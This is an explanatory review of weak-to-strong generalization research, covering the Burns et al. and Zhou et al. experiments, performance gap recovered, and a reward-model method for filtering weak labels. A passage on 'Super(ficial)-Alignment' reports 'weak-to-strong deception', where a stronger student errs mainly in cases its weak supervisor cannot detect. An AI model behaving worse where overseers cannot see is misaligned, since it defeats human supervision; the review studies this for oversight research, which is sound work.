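# Weak-to-strong generalization across several capabilities at once

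## The weak-to-strong experiment and the step from one capability to several

In weak-to-strong generalization, a large language model learns from the answers of a smaller, less accurate model and becomes more accurate than its teacher. Zhou, Shen and Cheng (2025), in *Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-Capabilities*, tested whether this also happens when one large model learns eight skills together, including mathematics, temporal reasoning and logical inference. They found that it does, and that the skills hardly interfere with one another. The large model did better when the teacher's answers were better, but retraining it on its own answers made it worse. They then trained a classifier to decide which of the teacher's answers to keep, which raised the large model's scores in most of their tests.

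Researchers study the effect because of a safety problem with human supervision. Developers usually steer a language model by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's outputs and training reinforces the ones they rate highly. This works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. If a model writes a million lines of intricate code, no reviewer can reliably say whether the code does what the user wanted or is safe to run.

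This problem is usually called superalignment, which the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) defines as ensuring that superintelligent systems act in accordance with human values, intentions and goals. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes the question in the announcement: "How do we ensure AI systems much smarter than humans follow human intent?"

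### A small model in place of a person

In 2023 nobody had a broadly superhuman model to experiment on. Earlier work had either stayed with theory and toy problems or studied people supervising models weaker than themselves. That December, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large model in place of the superhuman AI. They measured how much of the large model's ability the small one could bring out.

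The experiment has three steps for each task, all of which use fine-tuning (training an already trained model further on examples of one task).

1. Train the weak supervisor. The researchers split a dataset in half and fine-tune a small model on one half, with correct labels. The small model then answers the questions in the other half, and those answers are the weak labels.
2. Train the student. They fine-tune a large model on the weak labels alone. With no further refinement, this is plain weak training.
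3. Train a ceiling model. They fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score, the strong ceiling, estimates what the large model could do with a perfect teacher.

The ceiling model can be trained only in an experiment, because with a superhuman model nobody would have the correct labels. Burns and colleagues admit that they checked their student models against correct labels many times while developing their methods. As a safeguard, they kept about half of the language tasks and the largest model, GPT-4, out of that process.

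They sum up the three scores in one number, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student score − weak score) / (strong ceiling − weak score)

Suppose the weak model gets 60% of the test questions right and the ceiling model 80%, a gap of 20 points. A student at 66% has recovered 6 of those points, for a PGR of 0.3, and a student at 70% has recovered 10, for a PGR of 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on correct labels. PGR is less reliable when the weak and ceiling models have similar scores. If they score 78% and 80%, a one-point change in the student's score, which could easily be noise, moves the PGR by 0.5.

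### Why a student can beat its teacher

It is not obvious that the student should outperform its weak supervisor. Training rewards the student for reproducing the weak labels, mistakes included, and with unlimited data a student that fitted them perfectly would have a PGR of zero. The reason for optimism is pre-training, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict text. A model that can write complicated code has probably already learned a good deal about whether code does what someone asked for. The weak labels then only have to bring out a skill the student already has, which researchers call elicitation.

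Burns and colleagues found signs of both elicitation and imitation. Their students agreed with the supervisor more often than the supervisor was right, so they were copying some errors. But larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, despite having more capacity to copy. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. On the language tasks, stopping when accuracy peaked would have added about 15 percentage points of PGR compared with training to the end, but finding that peak requires correct labels.

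Both the number and the pattern of the teacher's mistakes matter. In one synthetic test on science questions, Burns and colleagues built weak supervisors that used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce their errors exactly, and it gained little. When they instead made equally accurate labels by flipping correct ones at random, the student did far better than its labels, because random errors have no pattern to learn.

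Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested the role of pre-training more directly. They took checkpoints from the pre-training of two open models, 154 from Pythia-6.9B and 317 from OLMo-7B. They trained each checkpoint to judge which of two responses is more helpful or more harmless, using labels from a weaker model with about a billion parameters. Early checkpoints, roughly the first 15 for Pythia, did not outperform this weaker teacher. Later ones did, and then the gains levelled off. Over the first 50 checkpoints, success correlated with how easily a linear classifier could read the right answer from the model's internal activations, with an R² between 0.44 and 0.90 depending on the model and the dataset.

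This fits the elicitation story but supports it less than it seems to. A 7-billion-parameter model at the start of pre-training is large but not yet capable. In the mathematical model that Yao and colleagues analyse, a student that starts from random weights fails even when trained on correct labels, so it fails to learn in general. They also acknowledge theoretical work in which students without pre-training beat their teachers through greater capacity or well-timed stopping, and they claim only that pre-training is necessary for weak-to-strong generalization in language models.

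### What the 2023 experiments found

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose pre-training compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. Their experiments covered chess puzzles, the preference data behind ChatGPT, and 22 language datasets turned into yes-or-no questions.

Results were best on language tasks. With GPT-4 as the student and a teacher at about the level of GPT-2, plain weak training typically recovered about half of the gap. In chess, the PGR was close to zero for the smallest teachers but could exceed 40% when teacher and student were close in size. The preference data gave the worst results. The student was trained as a reward model to predict which of two responses a person would prefer, and it usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. This is concerning because developers use reward models to align chatbots. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary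 human feedback will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

Their most successful fix on language tasks was an auxiliary confidence loss. For each question the student outputs a probability that the answer is yes. Plain training pushes that probability toward the weak label. The confidence loss pushes it toward a blend of the weak label and the student's own current answer, rounded to a flat yes (1) or no (0):

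target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's rounded answer

If the weak model gives "yes" a probability of 0.3, the student leans toward yes, and α is 0.75, the weight used for the largest students, then the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. Training on the weak label alone would have pushed the student toward no, but the confidence loss lets it keep predicting yes. The weight α starts at zero and grows over the first fifth of training, so the weak labels dominate at first.

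This loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest teacher and the largest student. The 25% baseline is lower than the "about half" above, which is the paper's summary figure for GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level teacher. The loss did slightly worse than plain training for smaller students. It also depends on a cut-off that rounds exactly half of each batch to yes, which is practical only when there are few possible answers.

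Burns and colleagues also tried bootstrapping through models of intermediate size. The smallest model labels data for a slightly larger one, which labels fresh data for the next, and so on up to the largest. In chess, where plain training worked poorly when the student was much larger than its supervisor, using two intermediate models improved the PGR, especially for the larger students. On language tasks the gains were small, and on preference data there were none. Zhou and colleagues later tested self-bootstrapping, a different procedure in which a model trains on labels from a model of its own size.

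Burns and colleagues tried choosing among weak labels by training students on only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class that the weak model was most confident about. This helped when the weak labels were very bad, around 60% accurate, but stopped helping once they reached about 70% to 80%.

### Where the analogy is too easy

Burns and colleagues name two ways their set-up may overstate how well the method works. One, which they call imitation saliency, is that future models will probably be very good at predicting what a person would say, and so could easily copy a human supervisor's mistakes. The students in the experiment had no comparable practice at predicting small models. To test how much this could matter, the researchers made copying trivial by adding the weak model's answer to the text of every question. In this extreme case, nearly the whole effect disappeared. Average PGR fell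 from roughly 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002 with plain training, and from roughly 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss.

The other is pretraining leakage. The students were pretrained on a great deal of text by people who could already do these tasks, very likely including questions much like those in the science dataset. No such text exists for abilities that no human has, so those may be harder to elicit. A side experiment with images is somewhat reassuring, because it shows that the effect can appear where pretraining never included the answers, at least for recognising objects. The teacher was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the student was built on DINO, a vision model trained on unlabelled images. AlexNet scored 56.6%, the student 64.2% and the ceiling 74.9%, a PGR of about 42%.

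### One student, eight tasks

Zhou and colleagues keep the basic design of this experiment. They divide each dataset into a labelled training set, an unlabelled training set and a test set. Weak models label the unlabelled questions, the student trains on those labels, and PGR measures its score against that of a ceiling model trained on human labels. They change what the student has to learn, how they mark its answers, and which models they use.

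| | Burns and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Student | One for each task | One for all eight tasks |
| Tasks | 22 language datasets, chess puzzles, preference data | Eight language datasets |
| Scoring of language tasks | Yes-or-no classification | Exact match with the correct answer |
| Models | GPT-4 family, closed | Qwen-1.5, open, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters |

A capability here means skill at one dataset. The eight datasets are GSM8K for mathematics, MC-TACO for temporal reasoning, SCAN for planning, CREAK for fact-checking, ECQA for commonsense, e-SNLI for logical reasoning, OpenBookQA for factual knowledge and SciQ for science. Three of them (MC-TACO, OpenBookQA and SciQ) were also among the 22 language datasets that Burns and colleagues used in 2023. A task-by-task comparison is still impossible because they hid the dataset names in their plots for confidentiality.

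Guessing scores 50% on a balanced yes-or-no test but almost nothing on mathematics problems. Two models that both get a yes-or-no question wrong must give the same answer, whereas wrong written answers can differ, so agreement between teacher and student is more informative when answers are written. Zhou and colleagues base their selection method on this agreement. The confidence loss, which uses a half-and-half cut-off, can't be applied to written answers without changes.

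The Qwen models are public, so other groups can rerun the work, but they cover a much narrower range. Most of the experiments pair a model with the next size up, such as a model with 0.5 billion parameters teaching one with 1.8 billion, or a 4-billion model teaching a 7-billion one. An extension pairs 7 billion with 32 billion and 32 billion with 72 billion. In the widest pair, the 7-billion student has only fourteen times as many parameters as its 0.5-billion teacher. Parameters and pre-training compute are different measures, but this gap is plainly much smaller than those of 2023, and smaller still than the gap between a person and a superintelligence they supervise.

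Zhou and colleagues train one student on all the tasks because a strong model needs many capabilities, and there may be no single weak model that has them all. The student should therefore be able to learn different things from different teachers. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) gives this idea some theoretical support. It analyses a teacher that specialises in one task and proves, under its assumptions, that a student can acquire that task while keeping what it learned about the others in pre-training. The proof covers one teacher and one taught task, and does not extend to a student that learns from eight sets of weak labels at once, each with its own mistakes.

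## What happened when eight capabilities were trained together

Before designing a way to choose labels, Zhou and colleagues ran diagnostic experiments on plain weak training. They used three teacher–student pairs: a model with 0.5 billion parameters (0.5B) teaching a 1.8B model, 1.8B teaching 4B, and 4B teaching 7B. Most of the results appear only in charts, so those scores are approximate.

The eight tasks vary widely in difficulty. The last column below gives the rough range of scores, from the 0.5B model to the 7B model, after training on correct labels.

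| Dataset | Skill | What the model has to do | Score, 0.5B to 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Mathematics | Solve grade-school word problems | 25–55% |
| MC-TACO | Temporal reasoning | Judge how long, how often or when things happen | 70–85% |
| SCAN | Planning | Turn a command such as "jump twice" into a sequence of actions | 0–80% |
| CREAK | Fact-checking | Say whether a claim is true | 70–95% |
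| ECQA | Commonsense | Answer multiple-choice questions about everyday life | 50–90% |
| e-SNLI | Logical reasoning | Say whether one sentence follows from another | 88–98% |
| OpenBookQA | Factual knowledge | Apply elementary science facts | 55–80% |
| SciQ | Science | Answer science exam questions | 75–90% |

SCAN can have an outsized effect on an average because the large models do it well and the small models can hardly do it at all. The small models' SCAN scores also have no room to fall.

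### One student or eight

For each pair, Zhou and colleagues compared one student trained on all eight sets of weak labels with eight separate students, one per dataset. On average, both approaches beat the teacher at every size and scored about the same as each other. Average scores for teachers and students ranged from roughly 55% to 75%, and the smallest models gained the most over their teachers.

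An average over eight tasks is a coarse measure. SCAN scores in this comparison ranged from about zero to about 40%, and a swing that large on one task would move the average by 5 points. Still, there is no sign that a student does much worse when it learns all eight tasks together. The choice of teacher mattered more. Larger teachers gave the same student better labels, and the student improved.

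A newer experiment had similar results for joint training. Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, trained four 4B specialists, each on one kind of puzzle, and used them to teach 8B students. In the simplest version, the student writes its own answers and training moves its next-word probabilities toward the specialist's. The scores below are percentages, and each student's score is an average over five points during training.

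| Puzzle | Specialist teacher | Separate student for each puzzle | One student for all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knights & Knaves | 57.5 | 55.0 | 57.1 |
| Quantum Lock | 46.6 | 39.6 | 37.7 |
| String Manipulation | 32.0 | 35.1 | 35.5 |
| Countdown | 42.5 | 41.6 | 42.1 |

The joint student did as well as the separate students on average, with about half as much practice on each puzzle. It did much worse than the specialist on Quantum Lock, but a student trained only on Quantum Lock did almost as badly, so interference from the other puzzles doesn't explain most of the gap.

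On average, these students did not beat their teachers. In a second method, a program checks the student's answers, and the specialist's only role is to strengthen some of the resulting updates. With this method, the joint student averaged 58.8% and beat all four specialists. The supervision is not purely weak, however, because the program's checks are always correct.

### Whether one skill's labels affect the others

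To test for interference, Zhou and colleagues either weakened a capability by replacing its labels with worse ones from a smaller model or removed it from training. They did this with GSM8K, and then with ECQA and e-SNLI together. Scores on the remaining tasks stayed roughly the same each time, so they concluded that the capabilities are relatively independent.

If this holds generally, a developer could use labels from a poor mathematics teacher without damaging the student's fact-checking, and could improve the labels for one skill at a time.

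The evidence is thin, though. The researchers tried only one of the eight ways to remove one task and one of the 28 ways to remove two. They describe no repeat runs, so it's unclear how much scores vary between training runs. Even without that variation, a score of 70% on a 500-question test has a standard error of about 2 points, and an effect of that size could easily go unnoticed.

The SCAN results are almost uninformative in the 1.8B-to-4B removal tests, because the student scored only about 3% to begin with. The 4B-to-7B runs are more informative because the SCAN score was about 30% and could have dropped. In the detailed charts for the runs without ECQA and e-SNLI, one panel is labelled with the name of a removed dataset. This is probably a mistake, since the panel's scale matches GSM8K, but it affects the only task-by-task evidence on mathematics performance.

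The experiments make large interference unlikely for these tasks but don't rule out small effects. They also don't measure forgetting, because every task scored in the removal tests still had its own training labels, and the researchers did not report how the student performed on the tasks they had removed.

### Skills that nobody is teaching

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the theoretical work on a teacher that specialises in one task, addresses forgetting. Its student is a two-layer neural network with a separate group of neurons for each task. A neuron is useful for a task if it points in the right direction, meaning that it responds to the combination of inputs the task depends on. The paper proves that training on the teacher's outputs turns neurons for the taught task toward the right direction and barely moves the other groups.

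In a simulation with two tasks, successful neurons for the taught task reached an alignment of about 0.95 with the right direction, where 1 is perfect, and neurons for the other task stayed near 1. Under ordinary fine-tuning on correct labels, the other task's neurons drifted toward the taught task's direction, reaching an alignment of about 0.8 with it, and so lost their own feature.

This theory matches the eight-task experiment poorly, although it appears to explain independence. The proof requires the untaught tasks to have more neurons than the taught one, count for less in the overall score, or both. In the simulation, the untaught task had 512 neurons and the taught one had 64. In the theory, the student also draws its own questions, nearly all from the taught task, and the training procedure transforms the teacher's outputs before using them. Zhou and colleagues use a fixed set of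 questions and leave the teacher's answers unchanged. In both respects, their training is closer to the ordinary fine-tuning that causes forgetting in the theory, although their questions do concentrate on the tasks.

The theory also covers only the first layer, where a feature can remain even as the model's answers get worse. According to the paper, fitting the second layer to the weak labels in the usual way would push the untaught tasks' output weights to zero.

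In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained 8B language models as reward models, using weak preference labels from one dataset, and tested them on other datasets about the same broad quality, either helpfulness or harmlessness. Success on the training dataset often failed to carry over. One student beat its teacher by 1.48 percentage points on the harmlessness dataset it was trained on, but by only 0.52 points on another.

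Le and colleagues suspect that weak training moves the student away from broadly useful features it learned in pre-training, so they added a penalty for changing its internal activations too much. When a student was trained on one helpfulness dataset and tested on another, the penalty raised its lead over the teacher from 0.60 to 4.41 points. The penalty did not help everywhere, and its success is only indirect evidence about the cause. But it suggests that pre-trained features do not always survive weak training without protection. Zhou and colleagues would not have seen this problem, because they tested each skill on the same dataset that supplied its training questions.

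### When the aims conflict

None of the eight tasks competes with another, so getting a sum right, for example, never requires getting a fact wrong. Alignment often involves aims that do compete, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, which can favour different responses to the same request.

*Super(ficial)-Alignment* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) studied a weak teacher supervising a stronger student on harmlessness while a second training signal favoured a conflicting aim. The student lost some of its harmlessness, as earlier work on conflicting aims would predict. In the reward-model experiments, between about a fifth and more than half of the losses were in cases that the teacher did not know how to handle but the student should have. A supervisor in the teacher's position would not notice those mistakes. Their share of the losses grew as the capability gap between teacher and student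 widened.

Yang and colleagues call this weak-to-strong deception, a strong term for a count of where errors fall. A more capable student has more knowledge that its teacher lacks, so more of its errors will fall in those areas even by chance. The researchers checked this for one teacher and found that the share of losses in such cases grew faster than the number of cases. This makes chance a less likely explanation, but it doesn't show that the student tracked what its teacher knew. They also found a similar pattern without any conflict, where they say they can't distinguish deception from the effect of the teacher's wrong labels.

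Even on the most cautious interpretation, adding a second aim changed how the student behaved on the first, partly where the teacher couldn't observe it. So the independence of the eight compatible question-answering tasks may not hold for conflicting aims.

### Where teacher and student disagree

Zhou and colleagues had the student answer the questions it had trained on and compared its answers with the weak labels to find out what it was learning. Each question falls into one of five categories. The counts below are invented, for a set of 100 questions.

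| Category | Teacher | Student | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | Right | Right | 60 |
| Only student right | Wrong | Right | 10 |
| Only teacher right | Right | Wrong | 5 |
| Both wrong, same answer | Wrong | Same wrong answer | 15 |
| Both wrong, different answers | Wrong | Different wrong answer | 10 |

The teacher is right on 65 questions here and the student on 70. The difference comes entirely from the questions that only one of them gets right:

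student accuracy − teacher accuracy = only student right − only teacher right

In the real data, both models were right on roughly 40% of questions for the smallest pair, 60% for the middle pair and 80% for the largest. In every pair, the student was right and the teacher wrong more often than the reverse. Zhou and colleagues take this to mean that the student learns the task and doesn't merely copy answers. This is reasonable, especially since the student had trained for two passes on the teacher's answers to these same questions and still gave different answers to some of them.

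The pattern also fits the theory in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), in which a student gains more the more it disagrees with its teacher. The larger pairs agreed more and gained less. However, two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right.

The questions that only the teacher got right are harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues see them as a sign of overconfidence, in which the student keeps its own belief instead of learning the correct answer. But overconfidence normally means that a model assigns its answers higher probabilities than their accuracy justifies, and the researchers did not report those probabilities. Such questions would arise even without overconfidence, because any two imperfect models will each get some questions right that the other gets wrong. A direct test would measure the student's calibration, which is how closely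 its probabilities match its accuracy. *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analyses the student's calibration error mathematically, so the idea is precise enough to test.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports a related experiment with 12 teacher–student pairs and 15 language tasks, tested on unseen questions. Where the ceiling model was right and the weak teacher was wrong, students scored 71.9%, so they had recovered much of their own latent knowledge. Where the teacher was right and the ceiling model was wrong, they scored 42.2%. The paper attributes the 42.2% entirely to knowledge passed on by the teacher. Some of those correct answers could be lucky guesses, since the questions have few possible answers, but the result suggests that a weak teacher can give a student new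 knowledge as well as bring out what it already has. It also confirms that students miss much of what their teachers get right.

### Retraining on the student's own answers

If a student is more accurate than its teacher, its answers might make better training data. Zhou and colleagues tested this with self-bootstrapping, in which the trained student relabelled all the questions and a new copy of the same model trained on those answers.

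The second student, a new copy taught by the first, did worse than the first. In all three pairs, the questions that only the first student got right outnumbered those that only the second got right. The researchers connect this to work on model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models gradually lose the variety of the original data. But they tried only one round of relabelling, and some later methods have improved results with a chain of students.

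In one experiment on the training data, they kept only the correct weak labels, then added back increasing proportions of the wrong ones. The student did best with the correct labels alone. For the 0.5B teacher, this meant discarding nearly half the data, so quality evidently mattered more than quantity. Sorting the labels this way requires knowing the correct answers.

Another experiment compared three kinds of training data: the weak labels, the relabelled data and a mixture of the two. The weak labels produced the best student, followed by the mixture and then the relabelled data. This is strange given the previous result that removing wrong labels helps, because the relabelled data has fewer wrong labels than the weak data.

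Zhou and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence and a lack of diversity. Relabelled answers already match the strong model's predictions, so training on them makes it more confident in those predictions, including the wrong ones. Weak labels come from a different model and expose the strong model to answers it would not have produced. Zhou and colleagues infer both parts from patterns of disagreement and did not measure the strong model's confidence or the diversity of the data.

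*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* provides direct evidence for something like the diversity part. Students gained more on tasks where their mistakes overlapped less with the teacher's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but it shrank to −0.35 after the researchers controlled for the accuracy gap between the two models. They acknowledge that this does not establish a cause.

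A simpler explanation may be enough. To be more accurate than its labels, a student must reject wrong labels more often than right ones. A student with a weaker teacher can do this because it knows things the teacher doesn't. A new copy of the same model lacks that extra knowledge and easily learns its predecessor's mistakes. This fits the synthetic test by Burns and colleagues, in which students gained little when they could reproduce the teacher's errors exactly.

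Under this explanation, the new copy could fail without becoming overconfident. To distinguish the explanations, Zhou and colleagues would have needed to match the weak and relabelled data for accuracy and then track the student's confidence as it trained on each.

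## Choosing weak labels with a reward model

Zhou and colleagues concluded from these experiments that wrong weak labels hold the student back, and that answers the student would have given anyway teach it little. They therefore built a filter meant to keep weak labels that are right and that differ from the student's own answers.

The reward model that filters the weak labels is a classifier that accepts or rejects each one, though the term usually means a model that scores outputs. Training the classifier requires no correct answers to the unlabelled questions, so in principle the method could still work with a superhuman student, when nobody would have those answers.

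### The goal

Formally, the aim is to find the subset of weak labels with the highest accuracy, on the condition that its distribution is far from that of the relabelled data. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

Here P is the distribution of the kept labels, Q is the distribution of the relabelled data, and the sum runs over every possible item x. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows as P puts more weight on items that are rare under Q. Suppose 80% of the kept answers to yes-or-no questions are "yes", compared with 50% of the student's answers. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19.

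The divergence explains the reasoning behind the method, but Zhou and colleagues never calculate it. They require only that it be "high" and set no threshold. The formula would also give odd results if applied directly to the two lists of questions and answers. If every kept answer matches the student's, the divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of total questions to kept questions, so discarding more data raises it. If even one kept answer differs from the student's, Q is zero for that item and the divergence is infinite. A usable version would need the probability that the student assigns to each possible answer.

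### From weak labels to kept labels

The method has seven steps.

1. Make weak labels. The weak models answer the unlabelled questions for all eight tasks.
2. Train the student on all the weak labels.
3. Relabel. The trained student answers the same questions.
4. Split the data. Where teacher and student give the same answer, that answer goes into an agreed set. Where they differ, the teacher's answer goes into one set and the student's into another.
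5. Train the classifier. It starts as a copy of the strong model and learns to accept the agreed answers and reject the student's differing answers.
6. Filter. The classifier judges every weak label, and the researchers keep the ones it accepts.
7. Train the final student, first on all the weak labels as a warm-up and then on the kept ones.

In step 5, training raises the classifier's average score on the agreed answers and lowers it on the student's differing answers. Zhou and colleagues reject these answers, even though the student is right more often than its teacher, because they trust disputed answers less than agreed ones. They also want to steer the kept data away from the student's own distribution, because retraining the student on its own answers had made it worse.

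The classifier's training data contains none of the teacher's differing answers, although these are the labels on which its accuracy matters most. If the classifier rejected them all, the method would be the same as keeping only the agreed answers.

The classifier could also learn a shortcut from the training data. Each question is always marked "accept" if the two models agreed on it and always "reject" if they didn't. A classifier could therefore score perfectly in training by recognising the disputed questions, which tend to be the hard ones, and ignoring the answers. It would then reject the teacher's answers to those questions too, whether or not they were right. The results suggest that the classifier did not rely entirely on this shortcut, because among disputed questions it kept a higher proportion of the weak labels where only the teacher was right.

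### A worked example

The invented numbers below show the method's tradeoff. They cover a new set of 100 questions, divided into the five categories of agreement from the diagnostic experiments.

| Category | Questions | Weak label | Weak labels kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 50 | Right | 50 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 15 | Wrong | 15 |
| Only teacher right | 8 | Right | 6 |
| Only student right | 15 | Wrong | 4 |
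| Both wrong, different answers | 12 | Wrong | 3 |

The teacher is right on 58 questions and the student on 65. They agree on 65 questions, and 50 of those answers (77%) are right. The classifier keeps all 65 and adds 13 of the teacher's 35 disputed answers, 6 of which are right. That gives 78 labels, of which 56 (72%) are right.

The kept labels are much better than the full set of weak labels, at 58%, but 5 points worse than the agreed answers alone. They give the student six correct answers that it didn't have, but also four wrong answers to questions it had already answered correctly, which could make it worse on those.

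So the method depends on how well the classifier judges disputed answers. The hypothetical classifier in this example judges them fairly well. If it had picked 13 disputed answers at random, about three would have been right, and the kept labels would have been 68% accurate.

No classifier trained this way is likely to remove the 15 shared mistakes, because its training data presents them as answers to accept.

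### When agreement misleads

In an appendix, Zhou and colleagues offer a proof that the classifier will select more accurate labels. Its main premise is that both models are at least as accurate on the agreed answers as they are overall. The way they build the agreed set doesn't guarantee this, although they say it does because agreement implies higher confidence. The teacher's overall accuracy is a weighted average of its accuracy on agreed and disputed questions, so the premise holds for the teacher only if the teacher is right at least as often when the student agrees with it as when the student disagrees.

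That is usually true, but shared errors can make it false. Suppose that out of 100 questions, both models are right on 20, both give the same wrong answer on 40, only the student is right on 25, and only the teacher is right on 15. The teacher is 35% accurate and the student 45%, but the answers they agree on are only 33% accurate, so keeping only those would make the labels slightly worse.

The rest of the proof has gaps too. It assumes that a classifier trained on agreed answers and the student's disputed answers will judge the teacher's disputed answers well. It also concludes that the kept labels lie further from the student's distribution, but it never bounds the divergence.

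How much this matters depends on how often models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more answer options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture shared more errors, and so did more accurate models.

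Agreement is weaker evidence when errors overlap this much, but it is still useful. For example, two models might each answer 60% of four-option questions correctly, with independent successes. If they give the same wrong answer on a third of the questions they both miss, the answers they agree on are 87% accurate. If they do so on 60% of those questions, accuracy falls to 79%, still well above what either model achieves alone.

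The overlap also varies widely between pairs of models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer, as a share of cases where at least one is wrong. For four pairs on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the rate ranged from about 2% to 47%.

The teacher and student models that Zhou and colleagues paired probably share more errors than most pairs. Both come from the Qwen-1.5 family, and the student has already made two training passes over the teacher's answers to the same questions it relabels, so some of their agreement is probably imitation. With enough training, the student would reproduce every weak label, and the classifier would have nothing to learn from. One remedy would be to train the student on half the questions and have it relabel the other half.

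Still, the premise seems to have held well enough on these tasks. In all three main pairs, the kept labels were more accurate on average than both the full set of weak labels and the relabelled data. With larger teachers, the classifier kept a larger share of the weak labels, and the kept labels were more accurate.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* compares 130 models on two sets of difficult questions and finds that the more accurate models make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different developers. If that trend continues, agreement between models will become weaker evidence that an answer is right as models get stronger.

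### How much the method gained

With the 0.5B teacher, plain weak training recovered about 30% of the performance gap and the reward-model method about 50%. The average scores across the eight tasks, shown as percentages in the table, are more precise. The table also includes scores for a student trained on as many randomly selected weak labels as the classifier kept, and for the strong model before any training, prompted with three correctly answered examples.

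| Teacher and student | Three examples in prompt | Random selection | Plain weak training | Reward-model selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B and 1.8B | 45.9 | 52.5 | 56.1 | 59.2 |
| 1.8B and 4B | 58.4 | 63.5 | 68.0 | 69.1 |
| 4B and 7B | 70.0 | 74.3 | 76.1 | 77.1 |

The method beat plain weak training by 3.1 points for the smallest pair and by only about 1 point for the other two. Zhou and colleagues call the 7B result comparable to plain training. They explain that the 7B model already does well and most of its weak labels are right, so the filter has little to remove. They report no repeat runs, so a 1-point gain in any one pair could be chance, although the method did better in every pair they tested.

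Both kinds of weak training beat the three-example prompt by a wide margin. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a few examples cannot fully convey what a task requires. Some of the difference may come from format, because a model that has seen only three examples can phrase a right answer differently and lose credit under exact-match scoring.

The comparison with random selection is the most direct test of the classifier, and selecting labels with the classifier did better by 2.8 to 6.7 points. But random selection also did worse than using all the weak labels, which raises the question of whether training on the randomly selected labels followed the same warm-up on the full set. Zhou and colleagues don't specify. If it didn't, some of the classifier's advantage comes from the warm-up rather than from its choice of labels.

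In all three pairs, students that skipped the warm-up and trained only on the kept labels did worse than students that went through both stages. Zhou and colleagues credit the broader range of data in the full set. But students that go through both stages may also train for longer than students that go through only one, and they did not test whether this explains the difference. A useful control would be a student that trains on all the weak labels for as many steps as the two stages combined.

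The method also takes more compute than plain weak training because it requires fine-tuning a model of the student's size three times: once to relabel the data, once as the classifier and once as the final student.

### Whether the gains grow with scale

In the two larger pairs, 7B–32B and 32B–72B, the method again beat plain weak training and recovered more than 30% of the gap. This is encouraging because a filter must work on large models to be of much use for superalignment.

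However, the paper's statements about the trend do not fully agree. It reports in one passage that the method's lead over plain training grows with the size of the student when the teacher stays the same, but in the next that the 7B student does about as well as it would with plain training. It also reports that recovery falls slightly as the student reaches 7B, but later that recovery becomes more significant as the size gap between teacher and student grows.

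These passages conflict partly because they describe different comparisons. There is much more to gain when a 7B student is paired with a 0.5B teacher than with a 4B one. The later claim also depends on how size differences are measured. Across the 4B–7B, 7B–32B and 32B–72B pairs, the difference rises from 3 billion parameters to 25 billion and then 40 billion, but the ratio of student to teacher size goes from 1.75 to 4.6 and back down to 2.25. The results can't establish how the method scales, because there are so few pairs and the teacher and student grow together.

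### What the average hides

Recovery varied greatly across tasks. The approximate ranges below cover both plain weak training and the reward-model method, for every teacher-student pair among the models up to 7B.

| Dataset | Skill | Performance gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Science | 60–140% |
| ECQA | Commonsense | 30–100% |
| CREAK | Fact-checking | 20–100% |
| GSM8K | Mathematics | 20–100% |
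| e-SNLI | Logical reasoning | 0–100% |
| OpenBookQA | Factual knowledge | 0–80% |
| MC-TACO | Temporal reasoning | 0–30% |
| SCAN | Planning | About 0% |

SCAN is the most troubling case because it most resembles supervising a superhuman model. The 7B student can learn the task from correct labels, but the smaller teachers can hardly do it. Neither method recovered more than a few percent of that gap. A filter can only choose among the labels it has, so it can't help much when nearly all of them are wrong. SCAN also uses an artificial command language, so pre-training may have given the student little relevant skill for the weak labels to bring out.

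On SciQ, recovery sometimes exceeded 100%, which means the student beat the ceiling model. When the teacher's and ceiling model's scores are close, a slight lead can push recovery well above 100%. In a mathematics experiment in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), the teacher scored 11.4%, the ceiling model 19.6% and a student trained on filtered labels 21.2%. The student beat the ceiling model by only 1.6 points, but its recovery was 119.5%.

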